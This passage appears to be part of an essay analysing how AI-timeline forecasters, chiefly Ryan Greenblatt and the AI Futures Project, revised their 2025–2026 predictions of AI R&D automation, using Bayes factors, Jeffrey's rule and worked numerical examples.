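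GPT-5, which came out that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress had sped up, but without the large jumps he had thought possible. The data also fitted a single jump with OpenAI's o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years.

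### From one-month tasks to full automation

Greenblatt's intermediate milestone is AI that completes one-month tasks with 80% reliability. He thinks AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially at about that point. Let M be the event that AI reaches it by the start of 2028, and let A be full AI R&D automation by the start of 2029. Then

$$P(A)=P(M)\,P(A\mid M)+P(\text{not-}M)\,P(A\mid \text{not-}M)$$

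Greenblatt put P(M) at about 25% because horizons would have to double nine times between his post and the start of 2028, or once every 96 days on average. At 170 days each, nine doublings would take until autumn 2029.

The same arithmetic helps show where he disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo. Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, by enough to cut the average doubling time from his 170 days to 85. According to Redwood Research, Kokotajlo gave this about 35%. With a doubling every 85 days, AI would reach the milestone in September 2027, so Kokotajlo should have given M at least 35%, which is more than Greenblatt gave it for all causes combined.

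Greenblatt thought A was unlikely even if M happened. AI would still have to automate research engineering, which he thought would probably take more than another year. It would then have to automate the rest of AI R&D, which might take three to 18 months. He gave no figure for P(A | M), so the 40% below is invented, and the 6.7% is the value that brings the total to 15%.

$$0.25\times 40\% + 0.75\times 6.7\% = 10\% + 5\% = 15\%$$

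His wording limits what these numbers can be. If "unlikely" means less than 50%, M accounts for at most 12.5 of the 15 percentage points. The other 2.5 or more must come from futures in which AI has not reached the one-month milestone by the start of 2028 but automates all of AI R&D within the next twelve months.

At the start of 2025 he had considered M "much more likely", again without giving a figure. If his two conditional probabilities were the same then, his 25% for A implies 55% for M, and Jeffrey's rule, applied to whether M happens, accounts for the whole revision. If he had given M only 40%, the same conditionals would have put A at 20% rather than 25%, so his view of what happens after M must also have become more pessimistic. He cites the long gaps after M as a reason for his lower figure, but doesn't say whether he had expected shorter ones in January.

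Greenblatt also gives a reason why these conditionals may change. If AI automates research engineering within three years, he would expect the last step, from there to full automation, to be shorter. But if that happens because research engineering turns out to be surprisingly easy to automate, he would expect it to be longer.

So the probability of A depends on how AI reaches the milestone. Suppose A has a 60% chance if AI gets there by improving across the board, and a 20% chance if it gets there because software work is easier than it looked. If the two routes are equally likely, P(A | M) is 40%. Evidence that raises P(M) from 25% to 45% then raises P(A) from 15% to 21.7% if the conditional probabilities stay fixed. If all the added probability comes from the second route, P(A) rises only to 17.7%.

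M may also be hard to check. Greenblatt warned that METR's tasks might not measure horizons beyond about eight hours, so he imagined an extended set of similar but longer tasks. Someone will have to build those tasks before anyone can tell whether M has happened.

### The Bayes factors behind the August revision

Greenblatt's two dates divide the future into three ranges, and each range's new probability can be compared with its old one.

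| Full AI R&D automation | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

The Bayes factor for arrival before 2029 is the new odds divided by the old odds:

$$\frac{15/85}{25/75}\approx 0.53$$

In effect, he treated the evidence of 2025 as about half as probable if full automation arrives before 2029 as if it doesn't.

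The middle range gained the most in proportion. If a lack of very fast progress in 2025 is evidence against arrival by 2028, it is presumably weak evidence against arrival in 2030 too, so on its own it should raise the probability of the last range most. The middle range can gain most only if some of the evidence is more probable under arrival in 2029–2032 than under later arrival. Steady progress on a fast trend is such evidence, because it counts against the idea that AI is about to level off.

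Greenblatt mentions both kinds of evidence. The following likelihoods are invented, but they show how the two could combine to give his figures.

| Full AI R&D automation | Before | Chance of no very fast progress in 2025 | Chance of progress at or above trend, given no very fast progress | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 36% | 60% | 15% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 72% | 60% | 30% |
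| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 80% | 50% | 55% |

If he had used only the lack of very fast progress, his probability of arrival before 2033 would have fallen from 50% to 40%. The steady trend brings it back up to 45%. This matches his account. He thought 2025 gave a reasonable case for raising the probability of automation by 2033, because it made extrapolating METR's trend more credible, but that the disappointment outweighed this.

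### Did he read too much into GPT-5?

A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt was updating too much on a single model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to avoid alarming the public, while still developing something better. If so, GPT-5's modest horizon would have been about equally probable for any arrival date, so its Bayes factor would be close to 1.

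Greenblatt replied that most of his update didn't come from GPT-5, and that the release had only prompted him to write up his views on the year. This seems fair, since he had already counted the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 as evidence against very fast progress before GPT-5 came out.

But eight months is a short period for measuring a trend. In August 2025 Greenblatt had calculated a doubling time of 135 days, but in early 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, or about 106 days. That is close to the 96 days that M required, although his estimate was for 50% reliability and M requires 80%. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend even though the public saw it as a flop. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 reversed opinion a few months later.

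### The return to 26% in early 2026

Greenblatt made most of his second revision in February 2026 and refined it in March. He now put full automation by the end of 2028 at "a bit below 30%", or perhaps 26%. The end of 2028 is the start of 2029, so this is the same event to which he had given 15%. The Bayes factor is

$$\frac{26/74}{15/85}\approx 2.0$$

Multiplied together, the two factors give about 1.05, so the second revision nearly cancels the first.

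By March 2026 Greenblatt's probability was back to about where it had started, but less time was left, so it implied a higher hazard. A 25% chance over the four years from the start of 2025 corresponds to a constant hazard of 6.9% a year, the 15% in August 2025 to 4.7%, and the 26% in March 2026 to 10%. If he had kept the hazard at 6.9% and learned only that full automation hadn't arrived, he would have been at about 18% by March 2026. His 26% therefore implies a Bayes factor of about 1.5 for everything else he had learned in those fourteen months. The factor would be smaller if he had always thought arrival in 2025 or 2026 much less likely than in 2028. Three figures are too few to show whether he moves his forecast more than he should.

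His first reason was that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations. He didn't think this was much of an update by itself, because some models will always be larger jumps than others. But Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, even after he had seen the other two. His reader had wanted him to apply much the same standard to GPT-5.

Greenblatt didn't say how improbable he had thought such results. By contrast, Cotra had published a range for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Readers could use that range to judge how unexpected February's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was.

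He also expected developers to use much more computation for training in 2026 and to get large returns from it. This and the new results reversed his expectation that progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025.

### Large tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt's other main reason was that AI had completed software tasks that would take people months or years. For example, Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) almost entirely by itself. In such tasks, an AI can write tests for its own work and keep making changes until the work passes. The AI often makes poor decisions, but the tests help it recover.

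Greenblatt tried this himself on two projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. He had expected 50% time horizons on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought they were around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times.

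The connection to A is less direct. Redwood Research lists some parts of AI R&D that are easy to check, such as building well-specified internal tools, but much of the rest needs expensive experiments or good judgement. When Greenblatt gave AI a research problem that people had already worked on heavily, it made somewhere from a few days to a little over a week of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

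These results look like the easy route to the one-month milestone, and reaching the milestone that way is weaker evidence for full automation. With the invented conditionals above held fixed, raising A to 26% would require raising M from 25% to 58%. If the whole increase in M came from the easy route, A would reach only 25% even if M were certain. A forecaster with those conditionals could reach 26% only by also becoming more optimistic about AI's broader abilities or about the steps after M.

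Greenblatt did become more optimistic about both. He took the results as evidence that AI was more capable in general and that reinforcement learning was effective. He also thought that horizons on easily checked tasks were now growing faster than exponentially, and that this made the same kind of growth more likely on other tasks. Finally, he thought very strong performance on easily checked tasks might speed up AI research even if people still had to supply the ideas.

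A commenter on the Redwood Research post argued that many of these huge tasks are collections of short ones. A large team could finish them by fixing one failed test after another, even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole project. The commenter proposed defining the horizon by how long each person would have to work. By that measure, the AI's horizon might be a few days or a week, instead of months or a year.

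Greenblatt broadly agreed, but pointed out that a one-week horizon matters much more under this definition than under the original one, because an AI that could match a team whose members each work for a week might speed up AI research a lot. This is a problem for anyone who updates through a horizon milestone, because a change in how people measure M also changes P(A | M). The commenter's forecast was similar to Greenblatt's, so they mostly disagreed about what the demonstrations had measured.

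### Precision and double counting

Greenblatt calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that he is likely to change them when he thinks about them more. He still gives figures like 26% because he expects that rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse. That precision is reasonable for a forecast, but the error grows in a Bayes factor calculated from two such figures. If the 15% and the 26% could each be off by 2.5 percentage points, the factor for the second revision could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8.

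Greenblatt doesn't count AI's speed-up of research as new evidence. Suppose a forecaster expects research to speed up by a fifth once AI reaches a certain level, and then learns that AI has reached it a year early. Every later milestone should move about a year earlier, but no further, because the forecast already included the speed-up. When Greenblatt learns that AI is more useful than he thought, he expects faster progress in the coming year, but his timelines get shorter almost entirely because AI is further along than he had realised.

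### Medians and the delay between milestones

Estimating P(A | M) by subtracting the first milestone's median date from the second's makes the gap look too long when delays are long-tailed, like the waits of one year or twenty in the first section.

Faster-than-exponential growth on easily checked tasks began somewhat earlier than Greenblatt's median date for it, but he says his timelines would have become shorter even if it had begun exactly on that date. Long tails also explain this. Suppose two independent delays are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 9 years, so each has a median of 2 years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, with a median of 10. If the first delay turns out to last exactly 2 years, the possible totals are 3, 4 and 11 years, and the median falls to 4.

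If a forecaster then learns that the first delay will last exactly its median of 2 years, the possible totals are 3, 4 and 11 years, and the median total falls from 10 to 4. The news rules out a 9-year first delay, which accounted for much of the long wait. Conservation of expected evidence still holds, because news of a 9-year first delay would have moved the forecast later.

Greenblatt expects faster progress after the first milestone, M, if M comes early, so the delays in his forecast aren't independent. A forecaster who assumes an early M would overestimate the delay after M by using the typical delay across all futures.

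### A revision stated in advance

In April 2026 Greenblatt came closer to what Bayes' theorem requires by describing a revision before he had the evidence for it. In its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic seemed to claim that AI had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of labour. For the claim to be true in this sense, AI help would have to be as valuable as letting every technical employee work four hours without AI for each hour that passed.

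Greenblatt thought the true figure was about 1.55. If he came to believe it was 4, his median for parity in AI R&D would move from five years away to 2.5, and his median for an Automated Coder from four years to 1.3. These are conditional forecasts rather than likelihoods, but readers can hold him to them because he wrote them down in advance.

He also gave a formula for how much faster AI progress would be if labour were L times as fast:

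$$\text{speed of AI progress}=\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computation for experiments, which the formula holds fixed. The final third is progress from larger training runs. A labour speed-up of 4 makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a speed-up of 1.55 makes it about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt wasn't sure of the exponent and thought values from 0.3 to 0.7 were somewhat plausible. For a labour speed-up of 4, those values make AI progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

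By August 2026 Greenblatt's estimate of the labour speed-up had risen slightly to 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project, which cites it as a private estimate. That corresponds to progress about 1.2 times as fast, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected for the year (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

In November METR published a much higher estimate, based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as Eli Lifland notes in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

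On that guess, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula converts this to a labour speed-up of about 4.2, slightly above the figure he had said would radically shorten his timelines. His April forecasts don't apply exactly, because a speed-up of 4 is less surprising in October than it would have been in April. But they still imply a large shift towards earlier dates if he accepts METR's central estimate.

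Greenblatt doesn't appear to have published a new date since then, although Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thanks him for help with modelling. How much he revises his forecast should depend on how much he trusts METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a labour speed-up of 1.7 to 1.8, which is about what he already believed. Outsiders can't easily judge which end is more likely. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

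## Revising a simulation model: the AI Futures Project in 2026

Greenblatt's forecasts combine a handful of probabilities, so a reader can redo the arithmetic by hand. The AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead work, uses a computer simulation. In April 2026 the group changed the simulation's inputs. In August Halstead reweighted its outputs, and in November the group discarded the simulated futures that did not match a new measurement. Each of these methods uses a different assumption in place of the missing likelihood.

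### How the model produces a distribution

The simulation tracks effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), which Cotra also projected. As effective compute grows, AI systems do more of the coding and research at AI companies, so algorithms improve faster. An Automated Coder (AC) arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) usually follows after a period the group calls takeoff.

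Nobody knows the required level or how fast AI will approach it, so each forecaster gives every uncertain input a probability distribution. The program draws one value for each input, simulates a future and records when each milestone arrives. It repeats this many times with new draws. If an AC arrives before 2030 in 70% of the runs, the model's probability for that is 70%.

If the program draws its inputs independently, changing the distribution of one input is an application of Jeffrey's rule. The cells of the partition are the possible values of that input, and the probability of each arrival date given a value stays the same.

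The median date across all the runs can differ a lot from the date in a single run with every input at its median, just as the sum of median delays can differ from the median total delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers confused such figures by comparing the new model's median-input run with the date in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025. That date was close to the authors' single most likely year, which is usually earlier than the median. The website's default run also used Lifland's inputs, though the newspapers presented it as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

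In episode *50* of the AXRP podcast, Lifland explained that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they started writing the scenario. By publication his median had moved slightly later, but resetting the story in 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

### The April revision

In April Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Two of the changed inputs are easy to interpret. Kokotajlo cut his median for the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an AC would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he cut that to one year.

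On a plain exponential trend, the wait is the number of doublings still needed times the doubling time d:

$$\text{wait}=d\times N,\qquad N=\log_2\frac{\text{horizon required}}{\text{horizon now}}$$

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so Kokotajlo's requirement fell from 6,000 hours to 2,000. Suppose the longest 80% horizon in February 2026 was one hour. The last column gives the wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which is d × (1 − 0.9^N)/0.1, where d is the length of the first doubling and N is the number of doublings.

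| Doubling time now | Horizon required | Doublings | Wait, plain exponential | Wait, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months | 29 months |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 60 months | 38 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |

On the plain exponential, the shorter doubling time alone shortens the forecast by 19 months, and the lower requirement alone shortens it by 9. Together they shorten it by 25 months rather than 28, because the doublings that Kokotajlo no longer requires would also have been shorter. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings regardless of the starting horizon.

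The plain exponential puts an AC in late 2031 with the old inputs and autumn 2029 with the new ones, both well after Kokotajlo's medians. The accelerating trend gives mid-2029 and spring 2028, much closer to those medians. With that trend, the lower required horizon brings the date forward by less than three months, because the last few doublings pass quickly. Knowing the required horizon therefore matters much less to someone who expects strong acceleration than to someone who expects a plain exponential.

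The full model also makes the horizon depend on effective compute rather than directly on the date, so the horizon grows more slowly if developers run short of computation and faster if AI speeds up research. The published date is a median over many uncertain runs. The two inputs can't fully explain Lifland's revision. AI Futures Project reports no change to his required horizon, and taking one month off each of 12.6 doublings shortens the forecast by only 13 months, but his median moved by about a year and a half. The group had also switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

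### Did Opus 4.6 count more than once?

Opus 4.6 affected the April forecast in at least three ways. Its measured horizon was one of the new data points, and it helped persuade the forecasters that the doubling time was shorter. Kokotajlo also said he lowered the requirement because the model was impressive.

One result can justify changing several inputs, because Bayes' theorem applies to all of them jointly. It is a mistake, though, to change each input enough to explain the whole surprise. Suppose a new system's horizon is two doublings longer than a forecaster expected, and he thinks a one-off jump and a faster trend are equally good explanations. He should attribute about one doubling to each. If he attributes two to each, his revised model implies a horizon four doublings longer than he originally expected. He can catch this error by running the revised model from an earlier date and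 checking whether it overshoots known results.

A statistical fit avoids the problem for the level and slope of a trend because it estimates both from the same points. The group instead chose its doubling times by judgement, for reasons that rest largely on the same measurements: METR's faster new trend, new results that continued the fast growth since 2024, and further analysis of existing data points.

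Lowering the required time horizon takes different evidence, because METR's figure for Opus 4.6 measures the horizon the model has reached, not the horizon a company would need before it gave up its engineers. Kokotajlo's experience with the model can be evidence about the requirement if he found the model more useful than he would have expected from its horizon. The relevant Bayes factor is therefore conditional on the horizon.

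For example, using invented figures, suppose Kokotajlo had considered one year and three years equally likely requirements. Before seeing any measurement, he might have thought himself 60% likely to be this impressed if one year was enough and 20% likely if it took three. That factor of 3 would raise his probability for one year from 50% to 75%. But a system with a long measured horizon would probably impress him in either case. If the chances given the measurement are 70% and 50%, the factor is 1.4 and his probability rises only to 58%. Kokotajlo published no such figures, so it's impossible to tell how much he counted twice.

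Other evidence supports a higher requirement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He found that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. If he is right, an AI with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks may still be unable to replace an engineering team, and Kokotajlo's old figure of three years could be more accurate.

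### Three methods in August

By August the group had concluded that the time horizon was a weak guide for predicting an AC. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed strongly about how much the horizon's growth would accelerate. The group added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC requires.

Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

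$$\text{wait}=d\times\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_{now}-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the resulting date as May 2028.

The required uplift is easier to guess than the required horizon, and raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The current uplift is harder to guess. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study whose results METR thinks are too low. Starting from 1.04, the wait is 44 months. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4, and the group derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from their surveys after correcting for an unusually strong model.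 With those two figures, the wait is nine months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time, 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt.

The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating a leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow and used medians of five- to sevenfold a year. If an AC would correspond to thirty times today's revenue, the wait is 18 months at tenfold annual growth and 23 months at sixfold. The method includes the index so that a slowdown in building data centres, or a speed-up from automated research, can change the forecast date.

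Readers of the AI Futures Project post trusted this method least. It depends on a link between revenue and ability, which would break in either of two cases they raised. One reader pointed out that revenue can keep rising through adoption and financing deals, and another noted that competition could hold revenue down however capable AI becomes.

Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the model averages the distributions:

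$$P(\text{AC by }t)=w_{H}P_{H}(t)+w_{U}P_{U}(t)+w_{R}P_{R}(t)$$

The subscripts stand for horizon, uplift and revenue, and the weights add up to 1. The group gave uplift the most weight. As new evidence comes in, the weights should change according to how probable that evidence was under each method, as they did in Davidson's forecast.

### What the agreement is worth

All three methods gave similar dates for an AC. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and became slightly more confident in his forecast. The weighted average doesn't produce that extra confidence, because averaging three identical distributions gives the same distribution, not a narrower one. Kokotajlo added the confidence by hand, and the right amount depends on how independent the methods' errors are.

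Suppose each method's estimate of the date has a standard deviation of 12 months and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

$$12\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}\ \text{months}$$

With independent errors it is 6.9 months. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 11.2, barely better than one method alone.

The correlation is probably high, because all three methods feed into the same simulation, use the same projections of computation, and rely on inputs guessed by the same person. Better AI systems lengthen the horizon, help engineers more and bring in more revenue, so one cause could push all three trends off course. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that both its capability index and METR's horizon had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If gains from that technique run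 out, forecasts based on either measure will be too early.

Kokotajlo chose his inputs without first doing the calculations in his head, which is some protection against choosing them to make the results agree. The group did its best not to look at results beforehand, but admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming its views. Lifland, however, looked at the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs. It helps that the group picked the methods before seeing that they agreed. A reply to the forum copy of the AI Futures Project's April post had already listed uplift studies, and perhaps revenue, as the evidence to look for next.

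The forecasters' own distributions for an AC give another reason for doubt.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These people work together, use the same program and have seen much the same evidence, yet their medians span more than two years and their 90th percentiles span forty. If the three methods determined the date precisely, the forecasters should agree more closely. Some of the agreement between Kokotajlo's methods probably comes from his own judgment. He became only slightly more confident, which seems about right.

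### Halstead's reweighting is Jeffrey's rule

Halstead joined the forecasts in August. With his inputs, the model gave an AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. This felt too confident to him, mainly because the model might leave out unknown problems, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

He also wanted a distribution for TED-AI, and derived it from the model instead of guessing it separately. Each run contains a date for both milestones, so he reweighted the runs to make the AC dates match his own distribution, then read off the TED-AI dates from the weighted runs.

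The next table simplifies this to three date ranges and treats "nearly 90%" as 90%. Halstead used a whole distribution, so his weights varied with the exact date. The TED-AI percentages are invented.

| AC arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight | TED-AI by January 2032, given this range | TED-AI by January 2035, given this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 70% | 90% |
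| 2030–2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Each weight is a range's new probability divided by its old one. With the model's probabilities, TED-AI has a 51% chance of arriving by January 2032 and a 73% chance by January 2035. Using Halstead's probabilities lowers those chances to 44% and 64% and moves the median from late 2031 to late 2032.

This is the calculation Jeffrey used for the cloth, with AC dates in place of colours and TED-AI in place of a sale. All the runs in a range get the same weight, so their proportions within the range don't change, and neither does the chance of TED-AI given that range. With Halstead's finer weights, the same holds for each AC date.

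Unlike the man with the cloth, who had believed his old probabilities, Halstead never held the model's 70% as his own opinion. He was combining his own view of when an AC will arrive with the model's account of what follows, more than revising his beliefs after an experience. That is a sensible use of the rule if he trusts the model's account of what follows more than its forecast of when an AC will arrive. We can measure his doubts from the weights, which are equivalent to evidence 2/0.86, or 2.3, times as probable if an AC arrives in 2035 or later as if it arrives before 2030.

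The weak point is rigidity, which requires that Halstead's reasons for expecting a later AC have no bearing on the length of takeoff. An overlooked difficulty that affects only coding might meet this requirement. But he also suggested that AI's reasoning habits and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) could become the bottleneck for an AC. If companies didn't trust AI enough to dismiss their engineers, they would probably also be slow to hand over research, which would lengthen takeoff.

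Halstead also considered preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which point the other way. They suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a sign that an AC was nearer. The finding bears even more directly on takeoff, because an AI that can already do all the coding still needs taste to do research. Reweighting by AC date can't represent that effect, but Halstead accounted for the P-Zero research in the right place, when he set the model's inputs for taste.

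Reweighting is also unreliable where there are few runs. Halstead gave a 10% chance that an AC would arrive after January 2050 or never. If only 2% of the runs ended that way, each would have to count five times, and the results for late dates would depend on a few runs. If no runs did, no weight could produce the 10%, for the same reason that Jeffrey's rule can't raise a probability from zero.

### Caps and floors change the conditionals

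Halstead then adjusted the length of takeoff. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, and he thought this automation would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. For each run, he drew a maximum length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. If the gap between the AC and TED-AI exceeded the maximum, he shortened it to the maximum. He also worried about unknown steps that have to happen one after another, so with a 25% probability he raised any takeoff shorter than six months to six months.

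If a run has an AC arriving in 2029 and TED-AI eight years later, then after the caps the gap has a 50% chance of staying at eight years, a 25% chance of falling to five and a 25% chance of falling to two. The caps change the probability of TED-AI given the AC date, but not the AC date itself. Jeffrey's rule forbids this, so Halstead needed a separate reason for the change, and the missing hardware research is one.

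The caps have a definite effect on the invented example. If an AC arrives before 2030, 10% of runs have no TED-AI by January 2035. Half of these get a cap of two or five years, which brings TED-AI in before that date, so the 90% becomes 95%. If an AC arrives in 2030–2034, only the two-year cap can help, and only if the AC comes before 2033. Suppose that is true of half the runs that miss the date. The 50% then rises to about 56%. With Halstead's AC probabilities, TED-AI by January 2035 has a chance of

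$$0.60\times 95\%+0.20\times 56\%\approx 68\%$$

The reweighting had lowered it from 73% to 64%, and the caps reverse nearly half of that drop. The floor has hardly any effect this far out. Because the caps and floors don't change AC dates, Halstead could apply them before or after the reweighting and get the same result.

His caps look too weak for the reason he gave. Half the runs have either a ten-year limit or no limit, so takeoffs longer than five years are still half as common as before. If they were common in the model, halving their frequency would not make them "quite unlikely".

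### Discarding runs in November

The November revision responded to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7. This is slightly below the 1.8 used in Greenblatt's formula, probably because they split the speed-up multiplicatively (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had implied less than a 4% chance that this factor would reach 1.7 by then.

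They kept the model and its inputs but discarded every run that didn't match the estimate. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. A company would rather rely on an SAR alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an SAR arriving before 2029 at 50%.

Discarding runs that don't match an observation is ordinary conditionalisation. The likelihood of the observation is 1 in runs with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 and 0 in the others. Its likelihood under a given arrival date is the share of runs with that date that contain such a speed-up. The simulation supplies the likelihood that forecasters usually lack, but only for evidence it simulates. It didn't simulate Halstead's feeling of overconfidence, so he had to choose the new probabilities himself.

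However, the method treats METR's estimate as exact, despite its wide range and Anthropic's redactions. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up research, found it "hard to say exactly how much".

Jeffrey's rule suits such evidence better. Suppose an SAR arrives by the end of 2027 in 85% of runs with a speed-up of at least 1.5, and in 15% of the others. A forecaster who fully accepts METR's estimate moves to 85%. One who assigns a 70% probability to a speed-up of at least 1.5 moves to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 15%, or 64%.

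The model gave this result a probability below 4%, so the result is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in the model's basic structure and thinks such a speed-up would have had a 30% chance if the structure is wrong. Using 4% for the chance if the structure is right, the joint probabilities are 3.2% (0.8 × 4%) and 6% (0.2 × 30%), so his confidence in the structure falls to about 35%. Updating only by discarding runs treats the structure as 100% certain. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

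Besides filtering runs, the group extrapolated two trends. Extending research taste in a straight line put an SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how the group treated uncertain inputs, and extrapolating self-reported uplift put it in mid-2028. When the group also required runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the filtered date moved later, because the runs that matched were accelerating less steeply. All the forecasters ended up expecting an SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought much of this revision was overdue, put the chance somewhat below 50%.

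### A different question is not an update

The assumption about a slowdown had changed the forecast. Until August, the group hadn't settled whether it was predicting when milestones would arrive or when they would arrive if nobody held AI back. Its documentation implied the first, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the second. From August on, all the forecasts were conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible".

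Let F be the event that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Then

$$P(\text{AC by }t)=P(F)\,P(\text{AC by }t\mid F)+P(\text{not-}F)\,P(\text{AC by }t\mid \text{not-}F)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives F an 80% chance, and an AC by 2030 a 60% chance given F and 25% otherwise. His overall chance of an AC by 2030 is then 53%. If he starts publishing the conditional figure instead, his forecast appears to rise to 60%, though he has learned nothing. Because some of the group had been giving the conditional figure and others the overall one, nobody can say how much of the change between April and August came from this kind of switch.

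The conditional forecast also leaves out some evidence. News that governments will probably restrict AI should lower the 53% but need not change the 60%. If someone slows AI down, the conditional forecast will be hard to score because F will be false.

Changes in the question also affect the longer record. The group has compiled both men's medians for AGI, which it now defines as TED-AI.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
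|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024–January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
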